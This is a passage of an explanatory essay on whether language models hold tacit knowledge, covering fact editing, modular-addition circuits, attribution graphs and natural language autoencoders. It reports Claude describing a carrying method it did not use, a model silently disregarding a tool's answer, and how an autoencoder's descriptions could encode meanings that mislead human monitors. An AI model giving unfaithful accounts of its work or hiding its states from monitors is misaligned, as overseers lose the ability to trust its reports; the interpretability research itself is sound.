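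Wright raised a different worry, that the causes inside a speaker might be sensitive only to the form of words and not to their meaning. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory that has to give the right meanings for whole sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it uses along the way. Neither disputed that the patterns can be evidence about a speaker's internal causes. That is enough to answer Quine's question about which grammar a speaker has, if having a grammar means having causes arranged in the corresponding way.

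### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies asked whether a neural network could have tacit knowledge in this sense. He wanted a notion stronger than fitting a rule but weaker than having the rule written down inside the network. Budding explains Davies's three conditions using an imaginary network that completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" with "Paris" or "Berlin".

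*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Here they are words, which stand for things by convention.

*Causal systematicity* requires cases that share a pattern to have a common cause inside the network. One mechanism should produce all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, however the question is worded, and another should produce all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that memorised each prompt separately might give the same answers but would fail this condition.

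A process is systematic only relative to some pattern, and that pattern may be the wrong one. Budding mentions a vision network that recognised pictures of horses by a watermark. Its answers may well have had a common cause, but that cause would have responded to the watermark rather than to horses.

*Syntactic structure* requires all the inputs of one kind to share a physical property that triggers the right mechanism. The term does not refer to grammar here. A drinks machine measures a coin's size and weight because it cannot detect the coin's value directly, and this works because all coins of the same value share the same size and weight. In a network, the shared property might be a unit that is active whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

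Davies thought that many neural networks fail this last condition because their representations are distributed, meaning that the network represents each thing as a pattern of activation across many units. The pattern also varies with context, so "coffee" may produce one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that if no pattern is common to both phrases, nothing guarantees that both set off the same mechanism, so the network isn't causally systematic and has no tacit knowledge.

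This argument does not justify its step from different patterns to different mechanisms. Suppose the activations for "coffee" are (0.9, 0.3) in one phrase and (0.7, −0.1) in the other, while those for "tea" are (0.2, 0.8). A unit that switches on when the first number is above 0.5 will respond to both coffees and not to the tea. The two coffee patterns have no numbers in common, but both fall in the region where that unit switches on.

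### Budding's weaker condition

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge if we relax the condition about shared properties. Inputs with similar meanings need not contain an identical pattern, as long as the model places them close enough together in its vector space to recognise them as similar and process them the same way.

Her argument relies on the design of transformers, the type of network most language models use. A transformer begins with an embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so "coffee" will usually be closer to "tea" than to "bicycle". The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. According to Budding, the embedding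 layer sorts inputs by meaning, a task for which Davies's networks had no dedicated layer.

That overstates what the embedding layer does. In GPT-style models it looks up one fixed vector for each token, so "coffee" starts out the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The two vectors become different only in later layers, which add information from the surrounding words. So when a word is repeated, the input already has the identical property that Davies asked for. The relaxed condition is more useful for different wordings of one idea, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars". If the model represents those two phrases similarly, the similarity has to arise mostly in the later layers.

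Budding admits that researchers have trouble confirming that similar inputs go through identical steps, and she does not claim that closeness proves her case. She turns to experiments in which researchers altered a model and looked at which answers changed for evidence of a common mechanism.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published the main experiments she relies on, which used early language models such as GPT-J. They wanted to find where a model stores a fact and then replace it with a false one.

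To find the place, they used a method called causal tracing. As Budding describes it, it works like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations as it predicts "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again but corrupt the activations, so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
3. Put the original activations back a few at a time, and note which of them bring back "Seattle".

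The activations that mattered most included those of MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work like a store of keys and values. The key is a vector the model computes for the subject, here the Space Needle. The value is the vector the MLP produces in response, which carries information about the subject, such as its location. Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier found MLP keys that seemed to correspond to patterns people could recognise, including television series and ranges of dates.

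To edit a fact, the researchers calculated a new value that would make the model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, then adjusted the MLP's weights so that the same key produced the new value. The method is called rank-one model editing, or ROME.

Since the same weights process every key, changing them for one key can also change what other keys produce. In a simplified version of the edit, the effect on any other key is

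*change* = (*new value* − *old value*) × (*k* · *m*) / (*k* · *k*)

where *k* is the key for the edited fact, *m* is the other key, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If the keys are equally long, the fraction is their cosine similarity. A reworded question whose key has a similarity of 0.95 to the original gets 95% of the change, and it will probably get the new answer too. A question about something else, with a similarity of 0.1, gets 10%, which may not be enough to alter the answer. (The real formula also allows for the keys that the MLP commonly receives, which helps to protect other facts.)

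Meng and colleagues measured generalisation by asking about the edited fact in different words, and specificity by asking about unrelated facts. Generalisation was high and specificity fairly high, though neither was perfect. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin then produces the statement that people walking there pass the Brandenburg Gate.

A model that had memorised each sentence independently should not behave like this, because changing one sentence would leave the others unchanged, like correcting one cell in the memory with the nutrients. Budding therefore regards the edited MLPs as a kind of common cause, and the results as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

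### Later tests of editing

Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the tracing results in 2023, then edited other parts of the model and found that those edits worked about as well. Causal tracing could apparently identify activations that were important for a fact without identifying the best place to change it.

This is a reason to doubt that a fact is stored wherever an edit can change it. Similarly, if a letter to Paris passes through several sorting offices, a clerk at any of them can cross out the address and write "Berlin". The letter will go to Berlin, but that does not show who wrote the original address, or that the clerk's office normally influences where letters go.

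Budding reports the result and concludes only that tracing may not reliably locate the common cause. A fact might be spread over several layers, or several layers might do much the same job, so that tracing finds only part of what produces the answer. She also notes that one unit often takes part in several unrelated processes, so an edit may unintentionally disturb other facts or even make the model lose associations it had learned.

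These experiments used models that are several years old. Budding thinks it is reasonable to assume that newer models also have tacit knowledge, because they perform better. But a larger model can also memorise more, so better performance is weak evidence about how it arrives at its answers.

### Similar vectors and shared mechanisms

Even at its best, the editing evidence may reveal more about similarity between vectors than about a common mechanism. Two inputs can be very close without being processed alike. With the unit that switches on above 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 0.49 have different effects. Two inputs can also get the same answer by separate routes. A network might have one unit that detects "coffee" after "drinking" and another that detects it after "cup of", each with its own connection to the output. (Networks do sometimes compute the same function in quite different ways.)

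The formula for the edit makes this a serious problem for Budding. How far an edit spreads depends on how similar the keys are, whether or not the original answers had anything else in common. If an MLP had learned a separate value for each wording of the question about the Eiffel Tower, but the keys for these wordings were similar, an edit to one would still spread to the rest. Researchers would see good generalisation and might conclude that the model had stored the fact only once from the start, when in fact their edit had given the wordings a new common cause.

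The nutrient example was misleading in much the same way. Several answers change together here because of overlapping keys, just as ten sentences failed together there because of a shared supply of nutrients. Davies's remedy was to look at revision instead of loss, but that does not help here because the edit is itself a revision.

Someone defending Budding could reply that a common mechanism in a network could only be this kind of overlap. If any change to one answer carries over to the others, they are hardly separate items in the network, whatever its weights look like. This reply is reasonable if the model's normal answers depend on the edited weights. But Hase and colleagues could also change answers by editing places that tracing had not picked out, which makes that dependence harder to assume.

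So researchers need to disturb the mechanism a model already has before they add anything to it. If they disable a component and the model can no longer answer any question about the Eiffel Tower but can still answer questions about other landmarks, that is some evidence that the Eiffel Tower answers had a common cause. The nutrient objection still applies, because the component might only supply something that several separate mechanisms need. The evidence would be stronger if changing what the component represents, rather than just disabling it, changed all those answers in the same way.

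### Is it knowledge?

Even if a model has the right internal causes, they may not deserve to be called knowledge. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a grammar is very different from belief. The blog post quotes Wright's version of Evans's example, in which a rat avoids a food that once made it sick. We might say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but the only thing it does with this "belief" is avoid the food. A person with the same belief can use it in many ways, such as keeping the food away from their family, feeding it to an enemy, or eating a little every day to build up resistance.

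Evans argued that a speaker's grasp of the axioms is more like the rat's. It affects only how the speaker uses and understands the language. It does not combine with the speaker's beliefs to produce new ones, and the speaker need not have the concepts that a linguist uses to state the axioms. We also cannot explain a slip by saying that the speaker knew the axiom but was not thinking of it at the time.

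Evans nevertheless kept the phrase "tacit knowledge", but *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that he should have dropped it. Evidence from learning, loss and revision helps show which theory of meaning matches the causes inside a speaker, but it doesn't give the speaker any grasp of that theory. The states it identifies also have "no connection to reasons, justification or concepts", and the post concludes that they are not any form of knowledge.

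Gascoigne and Thornton hold a stricter view of tacit knowledge in their book. *On tacit knowledge for philosophy of education* describes their aim as explaining what is tacit about it while preserving its status as knowledge. In *Tacit knowledge*, Thornton (2022) presents it as practical knowledge that has a conceptual structure and is tied to particular situations. A cook who shows an apprentice how to fold in egg whites and says "like this" seems to have such knowledge. She understands what she is doing and can tell when the apprentice gets it wrong, even if she cannot describe the technique in general terms. On this account, an activation pattern would not count as tacit knowledge merely because it affects which word a model produces.

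Gascoigne and Thornton's critics disagree about what knowledge requires. *On tacit knowledge for philosophy of education* objects that they conflate having concepts with having propositions. It describes skilled acts as exercises of capacities that are not propositional at their core, though people can know that they have these capacities and be aware of them. This account more readily credits knowledge to the cook who has no words for her skill, but not obviously to a language model, since it describes capacities that their owner can be aware of.

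Budding mentions the dispute about the word but sets it aside, and uses "tacit knowledge" because Davies and some AI researchers do. But her main example does not fit Evans's description of tacit knowledge very well. If editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also changes its directions for walking to the tower, the edited state combines with other information about Berlin. The same state could affect a travel plan, a quiz answer or a short story. In this respect it is closer to the person's belief about the poison than to the rat's state, although Evans would also ask whether the model has desires and projects of its own for the belief to serve.

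It is also odd to call this fact tacit, because the model can state it, answering "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Budding calls the knowledge tacit because an engineer cannot easily read it off the weights, which concerns what an observer can find out, not what the model can state. She also allows for a stronger sense, in which nobody could describe the internal structure in meaningful terms even in principle. Ruth's grammar is not tacit in either of these senses. The rule for making English verbs agree with their subjects would be a better test case, if researchers separately checked whether the model can state the rule and whether that statement is connected to how it produces verb forms.

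A simpler reason for caution about the word "knowledge" is that only truths can be known. People cannot know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, because it isn't. But a successful edit that makes a model answer "Berlin" gives it an internal cause for that answer, which may satisfy Davies's conditions just as well as the cause for "Paris" did. His conditions can help researchers identify what produces an answer, but before calling it knowledge, they would at least have to check that the answer is true.

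## Finding an unwritten rule inside a trained network

Editing a fact in a network can change its answer without revealing how it computes answers. To recover a rule, researchers have to describe the steps between input and output, then check that the network takes them. The best-known attempt studied a small network that had learned addition modulo *p*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

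Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, which it could not have done just by remembering answers.

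### Addition by angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers round a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

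cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is highest when *c* is correct:

score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine for the number 2, which is the right answer, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The scores are:

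| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

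This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to see whether it depends on the parts the formula describes. They measured the effect on the loss, which is lower when the network does better.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP units with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines | Rises 3%, with no change in accuracy |
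| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output scores | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except those five frequencies | Falls 70% |
| Remove the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five cosines and sines | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

The third result is the most striking, because throwing away most of what the network computed made it better at the task.

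The researchers also tracked the rule during training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The rule took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still failing on new pairs, so a test of its answers would have given almost no sign of the rule. The network started to succeed on new pairs when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

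### The same answers by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some use a different method. They called this method the Pizza and the one described above the Clock. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two being added. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre towards 3. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

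The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The Pizza's scores therefore shrink as the two numbers get farther apart:

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

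The complete networks of both kinds got every sum right, so someone who asked all 3,481 possible questions still could not tell from the answers which method a network used. This is Quine's challenge on a small scale. But the networks also give each possible answer a score, and these scores differ between the two methods. In one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%. An evaluation that records only the final answers would miss this evidence.

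The 75% also shows that a formula for the wrong method can fit fairly well, so Nanda and colleagues' figure of 95% would be more informative alongside the figure for a rival formula. Their interventions have a similar weakness, because Clock and Pizza networks use the same circles and removing a frequency should harm either kind. These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses circles, but weaker evidence about how it combines the two numbers.

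Later researchers have disputed that step. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks published by Zhong and colleagues, and trained hundreds more of their own. They found the Pizza's pattern of midpoints in the supposed Clock networks too, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

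McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that all these networks use one abstract method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Each circle in a network likewise favours a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one they all favour.

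At that level of description, Clock and Pizza carry out the same method in different ways, much as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store the unexplored paths differently. So whether two networks use the same rule depends partly on which differences count. Even the circle may not be universal. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks met their strict test for a circular layout, and fewer of the deeper ones did.

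*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives numbers as pictures, adds the numbers using the same trigonometric identities.

### Looking in the wrong terms

Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to have no such tidy method. When researchers broke down their activations into the frequencies that had worked for addition, they found a mixture of all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of frequencies, which suit numbers in their usual order, while multiplication has a different natural order.

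Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding the exponents 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. If researchers arrange the numbers in the order of these powers, the network's activations use only a few frequencies, and researchers can see that it multiplies by adding exponents. The rule looked too long to state until researchers described it in these terms.

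### How to make an attribution graph

A language model does far more than one task, and a single unit in it usually responds to many unrelated things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method for tracing how such a model arrives at a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to produce what they call an attribution graph:

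1. Train a stand-in for the model's MLPs. It consists of millions of "features", which are artificial units that training encourages to be active only rarely. Many of them respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the stand-in, and add corrections wherever the stand-in's activations differ from the model's, so that both produce exactly the same output for this prompt.
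3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explanation.
5. Label the remaining features, group those that play similar roles, and draw the connections between them.
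6. Go back to the original model, suppress some of the features there, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

People did the labelling mostly by hand, although researchers have since built tools that produce sentences directly from activations.

### Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their examples was 36 + 59. The graph has two main paths that run in parallel. One path estimates the size of the sum. It has features for a number near 36 and a number near 60, which lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. It has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they point to 95. (The full graph also has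 a path of intermediate precision.)

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature switched on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The same four numbers also form 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's input totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as before. At least one of them must therefore be high enough to switch the feature on, although neither pair makes 5. Since no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, the model needs other features that detect particular combinations first.

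The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the particular numbers.

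Lindsey and colleagues found the model using the same table entry in text that contains no sums. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a common cause than the edits to the Eiffel Tower's location, because the researchers swapped one existing part of the mechanism for another and the answer changed as expected.

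They also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. The model's explanation describes a method that works, unlike the account Wilbur Wright's riders gave of turning left. But the model does not seem to have used that method, so its report was not grounded.

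The answer of 98 is weak evidence against carrying, because 9 + 9 also produces a carry. Stronger evidence is that suppressing the last-digit features left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, so disrupting the ones should have disturbed the tens digit too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text by people, who describe carrying, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guidance.

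### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the same output as the model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same changes to both. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. For a smaller test model, the stand-in without corrections chose the same next word as the original on only half of a set of prompts. The corrections in step 2 make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

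The method also takes attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had picked out 1945.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The results show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but they are weak evidence of how often models work this way.

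Addition was an unusually easy case because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had earlier labelled features from examples of ordinary text and made many mistakes, such as taking the feature for 6 plus 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, for example, so similar mistakes about a feature that seems to represent such requests would be much harder to catch.

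### Other methods in larger models

Some of the other graphs show a simpler sequence of steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so even here the model does not rely on a single method. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers also found features for a possible end rhyme before the model began writing the line.

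Researchers have described how language models do arithmetic in at least two ways. Nikankin and colleagues called a model's method a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that each favour certain answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly by their size and partly by their remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, which is consistent with a version of the Clock. Claude's two paths have something in common with both descriptions, since a last digit is a remainder modulo 10. But some of its features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the Clock. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

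### When has someone found the rule?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of evidence. They trained tiny networks on simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several procedures compute this function. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

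Researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each do the whole task alone in a network with two hidden layers of three units each. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers also took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network where changing the activations always had the same effect as changing the matching step in the procedure. They found 159 such matches, including some for each procedure. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

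A task with two inputs has few cases that could show an explanation to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, fewer explanations fit, but the problem may persist in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion weights also contain structurally different circuits that carry out identical functions. This makes it uncertain where a model carries out a function, but not necessarily which rule it follows.

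Méloux and colleagues mention that people could settle for any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. That may be enough for an engineer. Someone who wants to know which rule the network uses needs evidence that a rule which merely fits would fail to produce:

| Evidence for a rule | Could a rule that merely fits pass? |
|---|---|
| It gives the network's answers on new inputs | Yes, as Clock and Pizza both do |
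| A probe finds the rule's intermediate results in the activations | Yes, because the network may not use them |
| Disabling a part that the rule relies on ruins the answers | Yes, if the real rule relies on the same part |
| Swapping one intermediate result for another changes the answer as the rule predicts | Sometimes, if both rules contain that step |
| It predicts scores, errors and the effects of changes better than rival rules do | Only if nobody has thought of the right rival |

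None of this proves that no other rule would do as well. Researchers who claim to have found the rule should therefore state which rivals they tested, which inputs they tried and at what level of detail they compared them. By this standard, the case for circles in modular addition is very strong, but the case for the Clock in particular is now doubtful.

Sometimes no short rule explains a network's behaviour well. Lindsey and colleagues write that only an overwhelmingly large graph can describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. It would then be a mistake to say that the model uses a textbook rule because the rule gives the same answers. Researchers can instead list the partial rules they have found, say which inputs each one covers and how they combine, and measure how much of the behaviour remains unexplained. They should also allow that better terms might simplify the list, as happened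 with multiplication.

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually conforms to the rule for adding two-digit numbers, and it does so at least partly by combining an estimate of the sum with a table of last digits. The table is itself a rule, since the model uses the same entry, 6 + 9, to add 36 and 59, to add 16 and 29, and to work out the date of a journal. Nobody has found a single rule in the model that covers all of addition.

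## Translating a network's internal states into sentences

Attribution graphs, like the one that revealed Claude 3.5 Haiku's table of last digits, take a lot of work for each prompt. Another approach is to train a second language model, the translator, to describe in plain English the activations of the model under study, the target.

Translating a network's internal states into sentences could reveal things that the network computes but never writes down, such as a guess about who the user is. But the translator is also a network, and its own workings are hard to interpret. Its sentences may come from its general knowledge of the world, or just repeat what was in the first network's prompt.

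### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators that answer questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a film review is positive, and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own activations for those placeholders:

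*new activation* = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

where *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the target's, and the bars mean the length of a vector. The formula scales the target's activation to the same length as the oracle's. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the new activation is (3, 4) + (0, 5), or (3, 9).

An oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others are about instructions the target received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

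Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that had been fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models played a game like Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" without ever writing it. The word wasn't in the prompt either. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For one of the three kinds of secret tested, having the target model complete a line such as "The secret is" still worked better than the oracle. Oracles are also often wrong, and they don't indicate when they are unsure because they weren't trained to.

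### Turning an activation into text and back

To use an oracle, someone has to know what to ask it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no questions, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the target model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a single activation into a few short passages of English. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors, without scoring whether the descriptions are true.

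Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries. Another Claude model wrote these from the text leading up to each activation, describing what a language model might be attending to. A penalty then kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of the summaries. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

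The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92), each squared error is about 0.15, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two parts together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

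### Case studies and their checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit", the description of its activation at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this activation affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its other endings were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

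The descriptions also helped researchers track down a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They saw the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of this explanation.

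In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had computed the answer beforehand, but also showed that it drew on both numbers, relying more heavily on its own. The descriptions were right about the main point but exaggerated how fully the model had disregarded the tool's answer.

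### Invented details

Many of the descriptions' claims are false. If the text is about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may mention a particular king who does not appear in the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the text, they found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

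The developers therefore advise people to read descriptions for their themes and treat them as hypotheses to test by other methods. They checked only claims about the text. Claims that the model suspects or plans something cannot be checked against a transcript and may be wrong more often.

### Identifying a state without describing it

In October 2026 two philosophical critics, Šekrst and Geld, argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training objective. They imagine a description that connects an activation with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model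 is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

A description with a high FVE therefore identifies the activation, but it may still be wrong about what the activation does. In the same way, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did. To test the claim about bad news, researchers would have to suppress the activation and see whether the model became blunter.

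Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the reconstruction error does not depend on which words carry which meaning. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "French" for German and "German" for French, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. Human readers would be misled, but the reconstruction scores would not change, so training could in principle produce such a code. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who initialised an autoencoder with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the standard version's 0.70, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

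These arguments are convincing about reconstruction scores, but the case studies do not rely on those scores alone. When the description of the couplet was edited, the rhyme often changed to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection. They reply that the edited word simply selects another region of the activation space, which leaves open whether the original state had the role that the description gave it.

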